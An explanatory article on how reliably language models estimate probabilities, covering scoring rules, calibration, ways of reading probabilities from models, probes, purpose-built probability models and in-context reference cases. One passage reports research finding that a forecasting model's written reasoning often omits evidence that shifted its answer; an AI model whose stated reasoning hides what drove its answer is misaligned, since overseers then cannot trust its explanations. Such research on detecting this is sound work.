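# Reliability of Language Models as Judges of Probability

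## What it means for a language model to judge a probability

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely things are. A funding office might tell a model about ten past projects and whether each met its goals, then describe an eleventh that hasn't started and ask how likely it is to succeed. The model might answer "65%". People can ask the same kind of question about a patient's return to hospital, an election, or an attack on a company's computers. A model that assigns a probability or score to a case is called a *judge*. The ten finished projects are *reference cases*, the new one is the *target case*, and the *base rate* is the share of successes in the population that the new project comes from. If four of the ten succeeded, 40% is a rough estimate of the base rate, because ten is a small sample and somebody chose which projects to include.

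The prompt, meaning the text the model receives, has to state the question, define "succeed" and set a date for it. It then gives reference cases, each of which pairs some facts with a result. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, use this kind of prompt for refund claims, containing a written policy, the new claim, and three earlier claims, each a short fact sheet with a line recording the decision. A prompt may also include other evidence, such as a base rate from a larger archive, an expert's estimate or recent news. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, make a request very close to the funding office's. They list AI agents with the share of hacking tasks each one solved, and ask for the share solved by one agent whose result they withhold. The output is a number between 0 and 1. Either the model writes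 it as text, or a program reads it off the model's internal probabilities for the next piece of text.

### Three kinds of target

The funding office's question is ambiguous. The office may want to know whether this project will meet its goals by the end of next year, whether reviewers would call it a success, or how often projects of this type succeed under stated conditions, such as on half the budget. "65%" could answer any of these questions, but it would mean something different for each.

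The project will either meet its goals by the date or not, so its outcome alone can't show whether the judge's estimate of 65% was correct. Correctness has to be checked over many cases. Of the projects given a 65% chance, about 65% should succeed.

Reviewers may disagree about whether to call it a success, just as people disagree about whether a comment is toxic. For labels like these, a probability of 0.65 can be exactly right about a single case, if 65% of the relevant people would choose the label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the example of an item on which people split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 over three labels. Scoring against one "gold" label treats the second and third choices as equally wrong. Scoring by squared distance from people's answers separates them, giving 0.86 for a judge that puts all its probability on the second label and 1.26 for one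 that puts it all on the third.

Testing against a gold label can also make an accurate judge look miscalibrated. Suppose that 60% of readers find each of a thousand comments toxic. If the majority sets the gold label, it is "toxic" every time, so a judge that gives each comment 0.6 appears to be 40 points too low, even though 0.6 is exactly the share of readers who find the comment toxic. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object to majority-label testing on such tasks for this kind of reason. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to two readings of the same output. A probability of 0.6 may express confidence that the model's answer is right, or it may estimate the share of people who would give that answer. The two readings need separate tests, and testing the second also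 requires deciding whose opinions count.

The success rate of a type of project is a *latent quantity*, a rate or probability that no single observation can reveal. Lorenz and Fritz contrast latent quantities with forecasts. One latent quantity is the chance that an attacker with given abilities breaks into a given system. This chance depends on the assumptions, and the outcome of any one attack is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates. An estimate is more accurate the closer it is to the rate those assumptions imply. Repeated trials can approximate that rate for some quantities, but nobody can run the trials for many of the risks people most want to estimate.

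### Chance and lack of knowledge

A judge might assign a probability of 0.5 to heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. One toss would reveal which kind of trick coin it is, but would not change the probability for the fair coin. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the fair coin *aleatoric*, because it comes from the process itself and more information of the same kind will not reduce it. They call the uncertainty about the trick coin *epistemic*, because it comes from what the judge does not know. Most real cases involve both. For example, a funding office assessing a new team could reduce its ignorance by reading the team's track record, but the chance that the lead engineer falls ill next spring would remain.

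A single probability does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge's ignorance and how much from randomness in the outcome, and asking the model how sure it is may not help. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI, descriptions of 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The model had to predict how a hundred rolls would fall and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its stated confidence averaged 91 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it was told only that the die was weighted. Its error was practically the same in both conditions, 0.53 and 0.54 on a scale that runs to 2. The model may have assumed that an undescribed die was fair. A small statistical model, fitted outside the judge to the rolls revealed so far, was much better at distinguishing the two sources of uncertainty. As more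 rolls came in, its estimate of the judge's ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while its estimate of the dice's randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true 0.89. When people dispute a label, their disagreement corresponds to the dice's randomness, so collecting more labels measures the disagreement more precisely but does not reduce it.

### How to score a set of probabilities

For each case $i$ of the $N$ cases, the judge gives a probability $p_i$ that the outcome occurs. The result $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not.

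*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It describes a set of predictions and cannot describe one alone, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the cases into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar predictions, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability $\bar p_m$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of cases $n_m$:

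$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_m-\bar y_m\rvert$$

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the outcome occurs than to cases where it does not. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, or AUC). This equals the chance that a randomly drawn case where the outcome occurred received a higher probability than a randomly drawn case where it did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the probabilities order the cases no better than chance, and 1 means they order them perfectly.

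The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, is the mean squared difference between probability and result. The *logarithmic score* takes the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to whatever happened:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 \qquad \mathrm{Log}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier and logarithmic scores as written here, though some authors reverse the sign. The two scores differ most at the extremes, which matters for rare disasters. If a judge gives an event a probability of 0.01 and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If the judge had said 0.001, the Brier penalty would be only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty would be 6.9. For a stated probability of zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

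Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and as strictly proper if any other statement does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. Suppose the forecaster believes $q$ and states $p$. The expected penalty is

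$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. The plain absolute difference $\lvert p-y\rvert$ looks just as reasonable and lacks the property. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 1, so the rule pays for exaggeration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. A judge can bring it to about zero by stating the base rate for every case. It also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a judge gives 0.8 to ten cases, six of which occur, and 0.2 to another ten, four of which occur, ECE is 0.20 when the two groups are in separate bins and 0 when they share one.

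### Twenty cases worked through

Suppose a judge gives ten projects a 0.8 probability of success, and six succeed. It gives ten others 0.2, and two succeed. The base rate is $8/20=0.4$. In the high group, six projects have a squared error of $0.2^2=0.04$ and four have $0.8^2=0.64$, for a total of 2.8. In the low group, two have 0.64 and eight have 0.04, for a total of 1.6. The Brier score is therefore $4.4/20=0.22$, slightly better than the 0.24 the judge would have scored by always giving the base rate. The judge's probability is 0.2 too high for the high group and matches the success rate in the low group, so the ECE is 0.10.

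A 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the 0.22 comes from. Group the cases by stated probability $p_k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the observed frequency in group $k$ and $\bar y$ the overall one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

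Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. In this example it is $\tfrac12(0.8-0.6)^2+\tfrac12(0.2-0.2)^2=0.02$. Resolution is the credit for sorting cases into groups with different outcome rates, here $\tfrac12(0.6-0.4)^2+\tfrac12(0.2-0.4)^2=0.04$. Uncertainty depends only on the cases and is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or $0.02-0.04+0.24=0.22$. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which means that it scores better than always forecasting the base rate.

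*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more intuitively, as differences between Brier scores. Replacing each 0.8 with 0.6, the frequency actually observed in that group, lowers the score to 0.20. The reliability term is the 0.02 by which the judge's own numbers score higher than these corrected ones. The resolution term is the 0.04 by which stating the base rate for every case scores higher than the corrected numbers. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the same decomposition for every strictly proper scoring rule. For the logarithmic score, the same twenty cases give $0.052-0.086+0.673=0.639$.

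The table sets the judge beside three alternatives on the same twenty projects, treating each distinct stated probability as its own bin.

| Stated probabilities | Brier | Log | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2, as issued | 0.220 | 0.639 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every case | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2, corrected afterwards | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.52 for every success, 0.51 for every failure | 0.248 | 0.690 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

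A judge that answers 0.4 for every project is calibrated if 0.4 is the base rate, but it is useless to the funding office because it gives no reason to prefer one project to another. Bröcker notes that the base rate is always a reliable but uninformative forecast. A judge can therefore lack information and still be calibrated. Its ignorance shows up as low resolution, and only when it is compared with a judge that knew more.

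The judge in the last row has the opposite fault. It ranks all twenty projects perfectly but still scores worse than the base rate, because an office that took 0.51 at face value would fund twelve failures. AUROC misses this fault because it uses only the order of the numbers. A judge can also have high resolution and rank events in reverse. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, a judge that gives 0 to everything that happens and 1 to everything that does not. This judge has the highest possible resolution, and only the reliability term, at its maximum of 1, shows the error.

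Language models often rank cases by probability better than they estimate the probabilities. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, now an old model, on tables of individual records. Across 31 datasets, its median AUROC was 0.72 and its median ECE was 0.24. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on some tasks, but on others it did no better than guessing. On many tasks its probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, even where it ranked cases well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested newer judges that return a verdict with a probability. Their ECE on one set of prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst-calibrated judge had an average confidence of 90% but was right in 67% of cases.

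Miscalibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Correcting the first row of the table to get the third required only known results, and the forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot add resolution. The corrected row makes the method look better than it is, because the 0.6 comes from the same cases used to score it.

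Scores from different sets of cases are not directly comparable. On projects that succeed 5% of the time, a judge that always says 0.05 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks far better than 0.22 though it reflects no skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise comparing forecasters on exactly the same situations.

### What the outcomes can settle

A single result can prove a stated probability wrong only if that probability was 0 or 1. If the judge gives the project a 0.8 chance of success and the project fails, the judgment may still have been correct, since an event with a 0.8 probability fails to happen one time in five. The failure adds 0.64 to the sum of squared errors, but part of that is bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided.

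Twenty results do not settle much more. Even when 0.8 is exactly right, six or fewer of ten cases will succeed about 12% of the time. The reliability term is also inflated by chance, because observed frequencies vary around the true ones. With ten cases in each group, a perfectly calibrated judge that assigns 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected reliability term of 0.016. The 0.02 in the example is barely above that, so most of the apparent miscalibration could be noise. If sixty of a hundred cases assigned 0.8 had succeeded, the gap would be five standard errors, and chance would no longer be a serious explanation.

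In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate how long it can take to evaluate forecasters when events are rare. Under generous assumptions, a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of beating a coin toss. At 55% accuracy, it takes 559 elections. Telling two good forecasters apart can take even longer. If the true chance of victory is 89%, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years of elections to score reliably better than one who says 85%, on either the Brier score or absolute error.

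Predicting many smaller results at once helps less than it seems to, because the results move together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a forecaster's successes in any two of $N$ states in the same election, $T$ the number of elections, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single success or failure. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the measured accuracy as

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

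Adding states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states in one election carry as much information as about 4.6 independent results, and adding more states could never raise that above five. Ten projects that share a funder, a year and an economy likewise carry less information than ten independent ones.

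## How a probability is obtained from the model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program picks one. These probabilities are for tokens rather than for events such as a project succeeding. Someone therefore has to decide how to obtain an event's probability from the model, and different decisions give different numbers.

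Suppose the funding office asks one model in four ways whether the office's eleventh project will succeed, then asks a second model built for such questions. The results in this table are invented.

| Route | Access it needs | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities for the next token | 0.75 | The weight on "yes" as the next word after this exact prompt |
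| Verbalized probability | Text only | 0.70 | A figure the model writes as part of its reply |
| Share of ten samples | Text only, but ten calls | 0.90 | How consistently the model arrives at "yes" |
| Probe | The model's internal activations, and many cases with known results | 0.58 | How often similar internal states went with a correct answer |
| One-pass decision model | A paid service or an open model | 0.66 | The weight on "yes" in a model trained to give calibrated probabilities |

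The answers run from 0.58 to 0.90, although the description of the project never changed.

### Token probabilities

For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a raw score $\ell_i$, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ is normally 1. Higher values flatten the distribution and lower values sharpen it.

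If the office's prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", the model might assign a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.20 to "no" and the remaining 0.20 to words such as "Based", which would begin a longer reply. A program keeps only the probabilities of the two permitted answers and rescales them to sum to 1, so "yes" gets $0.60/0.80=0.75$. The same logits would give 0.63 at a temperature of 2 and 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5. Changing the temperature therefore moves every project's probability towards or away from 0.5 without changing the order of the projects.

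The rescaling discards little probability if the prompt strictly specifies the answer format. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) read probabilities this way from two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, on 37 public datasets. The permitted answers typically received at least 99.7% of the probability.

The same method works for scores. If a judge marks a proposal from 1 to 5, a program can take the most likely digit or the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates the difference with two texts whose most likely score is 5 but whose averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so only the average separates them. In 92 of 120 comparisons across four models and two collections of human preferences, the average was more accurate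 than the most likely digit at picking the text that people preferred.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is free text, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. Each wording may get a low probability even if the claim is well supported. Giving the model fixed options avoids this problem, as does asking it whether its own answer is true and reading off the probability of "true".

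Many services don't expose token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did not return them, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them whenever reasoning was switched on.

Even when token probabilities are available, they can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check claims against source documents and return an analysis and a verdict in JSON, a rigid format that software can parse. On three public test sets, the verdict's token probability exceeded 0.999 in at least 99.4% of outputs. Its AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.37 on a set of news summaries and 0.52 and 0.51 on the other two sets. Three open Qwen3.5 models had AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49, and in four of six settings their wrong verdicts had a higher average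 log-probability than their right ones.

A likely reason is that the model writes its analysis before its verdict. Once it has written that a claim has no support, "no" is almost the only way to continue. The token probability then measures how well the verdict fits the analysis, so it can be very high even when the analysis is bad. Rescaling the probabilities can't help either, because they barely vary.

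*VERDI* introduces a method of the same name that scores the analysis instead. It measures how many steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the individual findings are, and how many of the quotations occur in the source. A small statistical model, fitted to cases with known labels, combines these measures with surface features such as length and hedging words. This raised AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.91 for GPT-4.1 mini, and to between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen models. The method works poorly when an argument is consistent but wrong, which was the case for 59% of the errors on one test set.

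Token probabilities did better on the company data that Qi and colleagues also used. They reached an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.81 for VERDI, on the simple check of whether a text made any claims about a job applicant. VERDI was better at checking whether those claims were accurate, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.72.

### A probability written as text

A *verbalized probability* is a probability the model writes in its reply, such as "70%". Asking for one works with any model that writes text, and it is the only cheap option for many commercial models.

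The term comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its success rate on questions of that type. They then tested the model on unfamiliar arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, token probability did best at 0.104, compared with 0.155 for stated confidence and 0.153 for the constant guess. Stated confidence required no access to the model's internals, but it was not reliably more accurate than token probability.

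Lin and colleagues also noticed that the trained model seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training data. Newer models state probabilities without special training, but *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as coarse and biased towards frequent numbers such as 10% and 75%. Rounding 68% to 70% makes almost no difference to the funding office, but rounding 0.3% up to 1% more than triples an insurer's estimate of the risk.

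One remedy uses the probabilities of all the numbers the model could have written. For the eleventh project, the model might give 0.5 to "70", 0.2 each to "65" and "75", and 0.1 to "80". It writes "70", but the weighted average is 71. Wang, Jiang and colleagues build this into the training of their models. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $N$ bins, assign each bin its own token $t_j$ and a representative value $f_j$, and compute

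$$\hat p=\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j\,p(t_j).$$

The estimate can now fall between the bins, but computing it requires token probabilities. A user who has only the text would have to ask the model several times and average the replies.

The wording of the request also matters. The reply to "How confident are you?" is the probability that the model's answer is right, which equals the probability of success only if that answer was "yes". If the model answers "no" with 70% confidence, the project's probability of success is 30%, and a program that records 0.70 has recorded the probability of failure instead.

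### Agreement between repeated samples

The office can also ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If the model answers immediately at a temperature of 1, this is just an expensive way to estimate the token probability of 0.75. Counting adds something if the model writes out its reasoning first, because each run may take a different line. With $r$ standing for one reasoning text,

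$$P(\text{yes})=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes}\mid r).$$

Suppose 80% of the texts argue that the project will succeed, after which the probability of "yes" is 0.99, and the other 20% argue the opposite, after which it is 0.02. The overall probability of "yes" is $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.02\approx0.80$. A single run would give either 0.99 or 0.02 and would not reveal the split. Ten runs give a better but still rough estimate, because if the long-run share of "yes" answers is 0.80, nine or more of the ten will be "yes" more than a third of the time.

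Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with the project. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on 296 questions about world events. They drew ten forecasts per question at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of forecasts that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37%. As an estimate of the probability of being right, agreement was therefore far too high at the lowest of these temperatures and somewhat too low at the highest. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50% across this range, so it did not reflect the growing disagreement.

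Even at a sensible temperature, agreement between runs doesn't rule out an error that every run repeats. If the model misreads the project's deadline the same way in all ten runs, its answers will agree despite the mistake.

### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and leaves the model unchanged. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many cases with known answers, saves the activations, and fits the probe's weights to predict whether the model was right. For a new case, the probe returns a probability that the model's answer is correct. In the invented example, the model answered "yes" and the probe gave that answer a 0.58 chance of being right.

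Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, built linear probes for judges that compare two answers to a question. They trained each probe on the activations at the last token to minimize the Brier score, using data from about 23,000 comparisons, some with objectively correct verdicts and some based on human preference. The table gives the resulting ECE for two of the judges. "Samples" is the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict.

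| Test set | Llama 70B: stated | Samples | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (as in training) | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Preference (as in training) | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (new, hard) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (new, easier) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

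The probes had the lowest error on most of the harder material and used about a tenth of the computation needed for ten samples. On RewardBench they did worse than asking the judge for a probability. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates, since the judges were right more often there and their usual overconfidence happened to match their accuracy. A probe may also carry over the error rate of its training cases, which would make its estimates too low wherever the judge makes fewer mistakes.

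The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues found a similar result for world events. Forecasts that Eternis-Forecaster 8B stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. A probe on the model's 21st layer had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at about 0.76, so the probe was no better at distinguishing correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The probe had also been trained on thousands of known outcomes, while the stated confidence came straight from the model. A fairer comparison would first correct the stated confidence using the same outcomes. The researchers did this on competition mathematics, with a model specially trained for calibration. There the corrected confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, although the probe still ranked answers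 better.

For another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did provide extra information about which forecasts were right. Its AUROC was 0.78, against 0.69 for stated confidence, and the advantage held after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed a probability.

Probes can also detect influences that the written reasoning omits. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the reasoning text changed no more than it would have by chance. In 78.5% of these 107 cases, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article instead, the written reasoning revealed the influence much more often. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions.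 For the funding office, a written explanation that never mentions the budget is weak evidence that the budget had no effect.

All of this needs access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models, and every new model needs its own probe.

### Models that return only a probability

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. A user sends it data, called the state, and questions, which can be of three types. A Choice question returns a probability for each of up to 255 options, a Score question returns a probability for each level of a rubric, and a Noul question returns the probability that the answer is yes. Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and independently. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

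Training a model to be calibrated is difficult. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. A reward based on the Brier score should in theory favour true probabilities, but Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that reinforcement learning on outcomes makes calibration worse. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders can judge its training only by the results.

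An open imitation shows one way to build such a model. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) adapts OpenJev, a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3.5-9B, to medical records. The prompt labels each option with a letter, and the program applies the softmax formula to the logits of those letters, with a temperature of 1.07. For yes/no questions, the program makes a second, similar adjustment. This is the token-probability method with extra training and a fixed format. The model writes no analysis before its verdict, so the verdict isn't influenced by reasoning it has already written.

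Deußer and colleagues ran the main independent test of Jev, sending it 346,009 requests for less than $10. Over 279,925 Choice answers, its ECE was 0.028. Its probabilities for yes/no questions were less accurate, and the direction of the error depended on how the questions were asked. On eight datasets with single questions, the average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while the true rate was 0.518. With many labels in one request, such as 28 emotions that a comment might express, the average was 0.209 and the true rate was 0.041. Jev handles each emotion separately, so its probabilities don't reflect the fact that a comment rarely expresses more than one or two. Likewise, if the funding office asks separately whether a project will succeed and whether it will fail, the two probabilities may not add up to 1.

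How a probability is read from a model may matter more than purpose-built training. Averaged over 33 datasets, Jev had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, and the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B had 0.075 when its probabilities were read from its option tokens in a single pass. The smaller Gemma model had a much worse ECE of 0.184, so the readout alone does not guarantee good calibration.

OpenAI now sells a similar service, the Decisions API, built on the model GPT-6 Luna. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its general release in October. Willison (2026) found in *Release* that it supports the same three question types as Jev. It returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. The zero may only be due to rounding, but a user who scores such outputs logarithmically must replace any zeros first.

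### Whether to let the model reason first

Asking a model to reason before it answers improves its judgments on some questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with sixteen other judges on 5,172 judgments. Jev's accuracy was within three points of that of GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, when the verdict could be read directly from the text, such as whether a passage supported an answer. Jev was 7 to 28 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the verdict. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but the gap appears on the tasks where reasoning should matter.

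When a model scores the quality of a text, by contrast, the evidence suggests that writing an explanation first tends to reduce accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Choi ran their judges with and without a short written explanation before the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanation reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores from 0.103 to 0.039. When average scores were used, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Dropping it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the explanation commits the model to one line of argument and removes the uncertainty it started with. Small models did need the explanation when they had to name the better of two texts directly, and without it the accuracy of one fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

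These models are old, and they were tested on scoring text, which is different from forecasting. Sarfati and colleagues tested forecasting with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger relative of the model they probed. They forced it to answer immediately by closing its reasoning section before it could write anything there. The immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of questions. Its stated confidence was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

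Reasoning therefore seems useful when the answer depends on steps the model can carry out, such as adding up a project's remaining costs. When the task is to weigh evidence already in the prompt, reasoning may do little except make the first answer more confident. A user who wants both the reasoning and the uncertainty can generate several reasoning texts and average the probabilities that follow them, as in the formula for repeated samples. The average reflects disagreement between the texts but does not correct errors they share.

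A reasoning model can also be reserved for doubtful cases. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence passed a threshold fixed in advance and sent the remaining cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new comparisons, they sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of tasks, with a threshold for each chosen from 100 labelled cases, they had to send 74% to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the cost. The method depends on Jev's confidence being low when it is wrong. On preference comparisons, between 12% and 21% of Jev's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6 Astra's. Part of that difference may come from how the probabilities were obtained, since Jev returned them directly and GPT-6 Astra wrote them out as text.

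## How labelled reference cases change the estimate

When the funding office adds ten finished projects to its prompt, the model's answer about the eleventh changes, even though its *parameters*, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The model treats the finished projects as more text to continue. After ten descriptions that each end in "succeeded" or "failed", the most likely continuation of an eleventh is the result that fits the pattern. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

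Labels in the prompt do inform a model, but they may not move its probabilities by the right amount. In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that accuracy barely fell when they replaced the labels with random ones, which suggested that the examples only showed the model what kind of answer to give. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth repeated the experiment in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), using open models of the time and as many examples as the prompt could hold, and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Wherever a model had been doing better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer, even when accuracy hardly changed. They also tested the models on a task that could not have been in their training data, identifying which of two of the researchers had written a private message. All but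 one of the models did better than chance.

### What an ideal reasoner would conclude

Suppose three of the office's ten reference projects succeeded. The leader of the eleventh has run such a project before, as had the leaders of two of the three successes and one of the seven failures. An ideal reasoner with no other information starts from odds of 3 to 7. It multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the feature is among successes than among failures. This is Bayes' rule:

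$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{feature})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{feature})}=\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{2/3}{1/7}=\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{14}{3}=2$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. With a single feature, counting gives the same answer, since three of the ten projects had an experienced leader and two of those succeeded. Bayes' rule becomes more useful when the new project has a combination of features that no reference case has. The reasoner can then multiply the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per feature, if the features are unrelated among successes and among failures.

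The 67% comes from only three projects, two of which succeeded. Someone who started by treating every success rate for experienced leaders as equally likely would estimate 60% after seeing those results. They would be 90% sure that the true rate was between about 25% and 90%, which is a wide range. Anything else they know about experienced leaders should also affect the estimate. Language models have a lot of this knowledge, so an answer other than 67% isn't necessarily a mistake.

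### When the reference cases are not a fair sample

The office may choose five successes and five failures to give the model plenty of examples of both outcomes, even though only 10% of its projects succeed. If the model treats these ten cases as a representative sample, it will start from a 50% chance of success instead of 10%, and its estimates will be too high.

The remedy is to take the wrong starting odds out and put the right ones in. Let $p$ be the stated probability, $\pi_0$ the base rate it assumed and $\pi$ the true base rate. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

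$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

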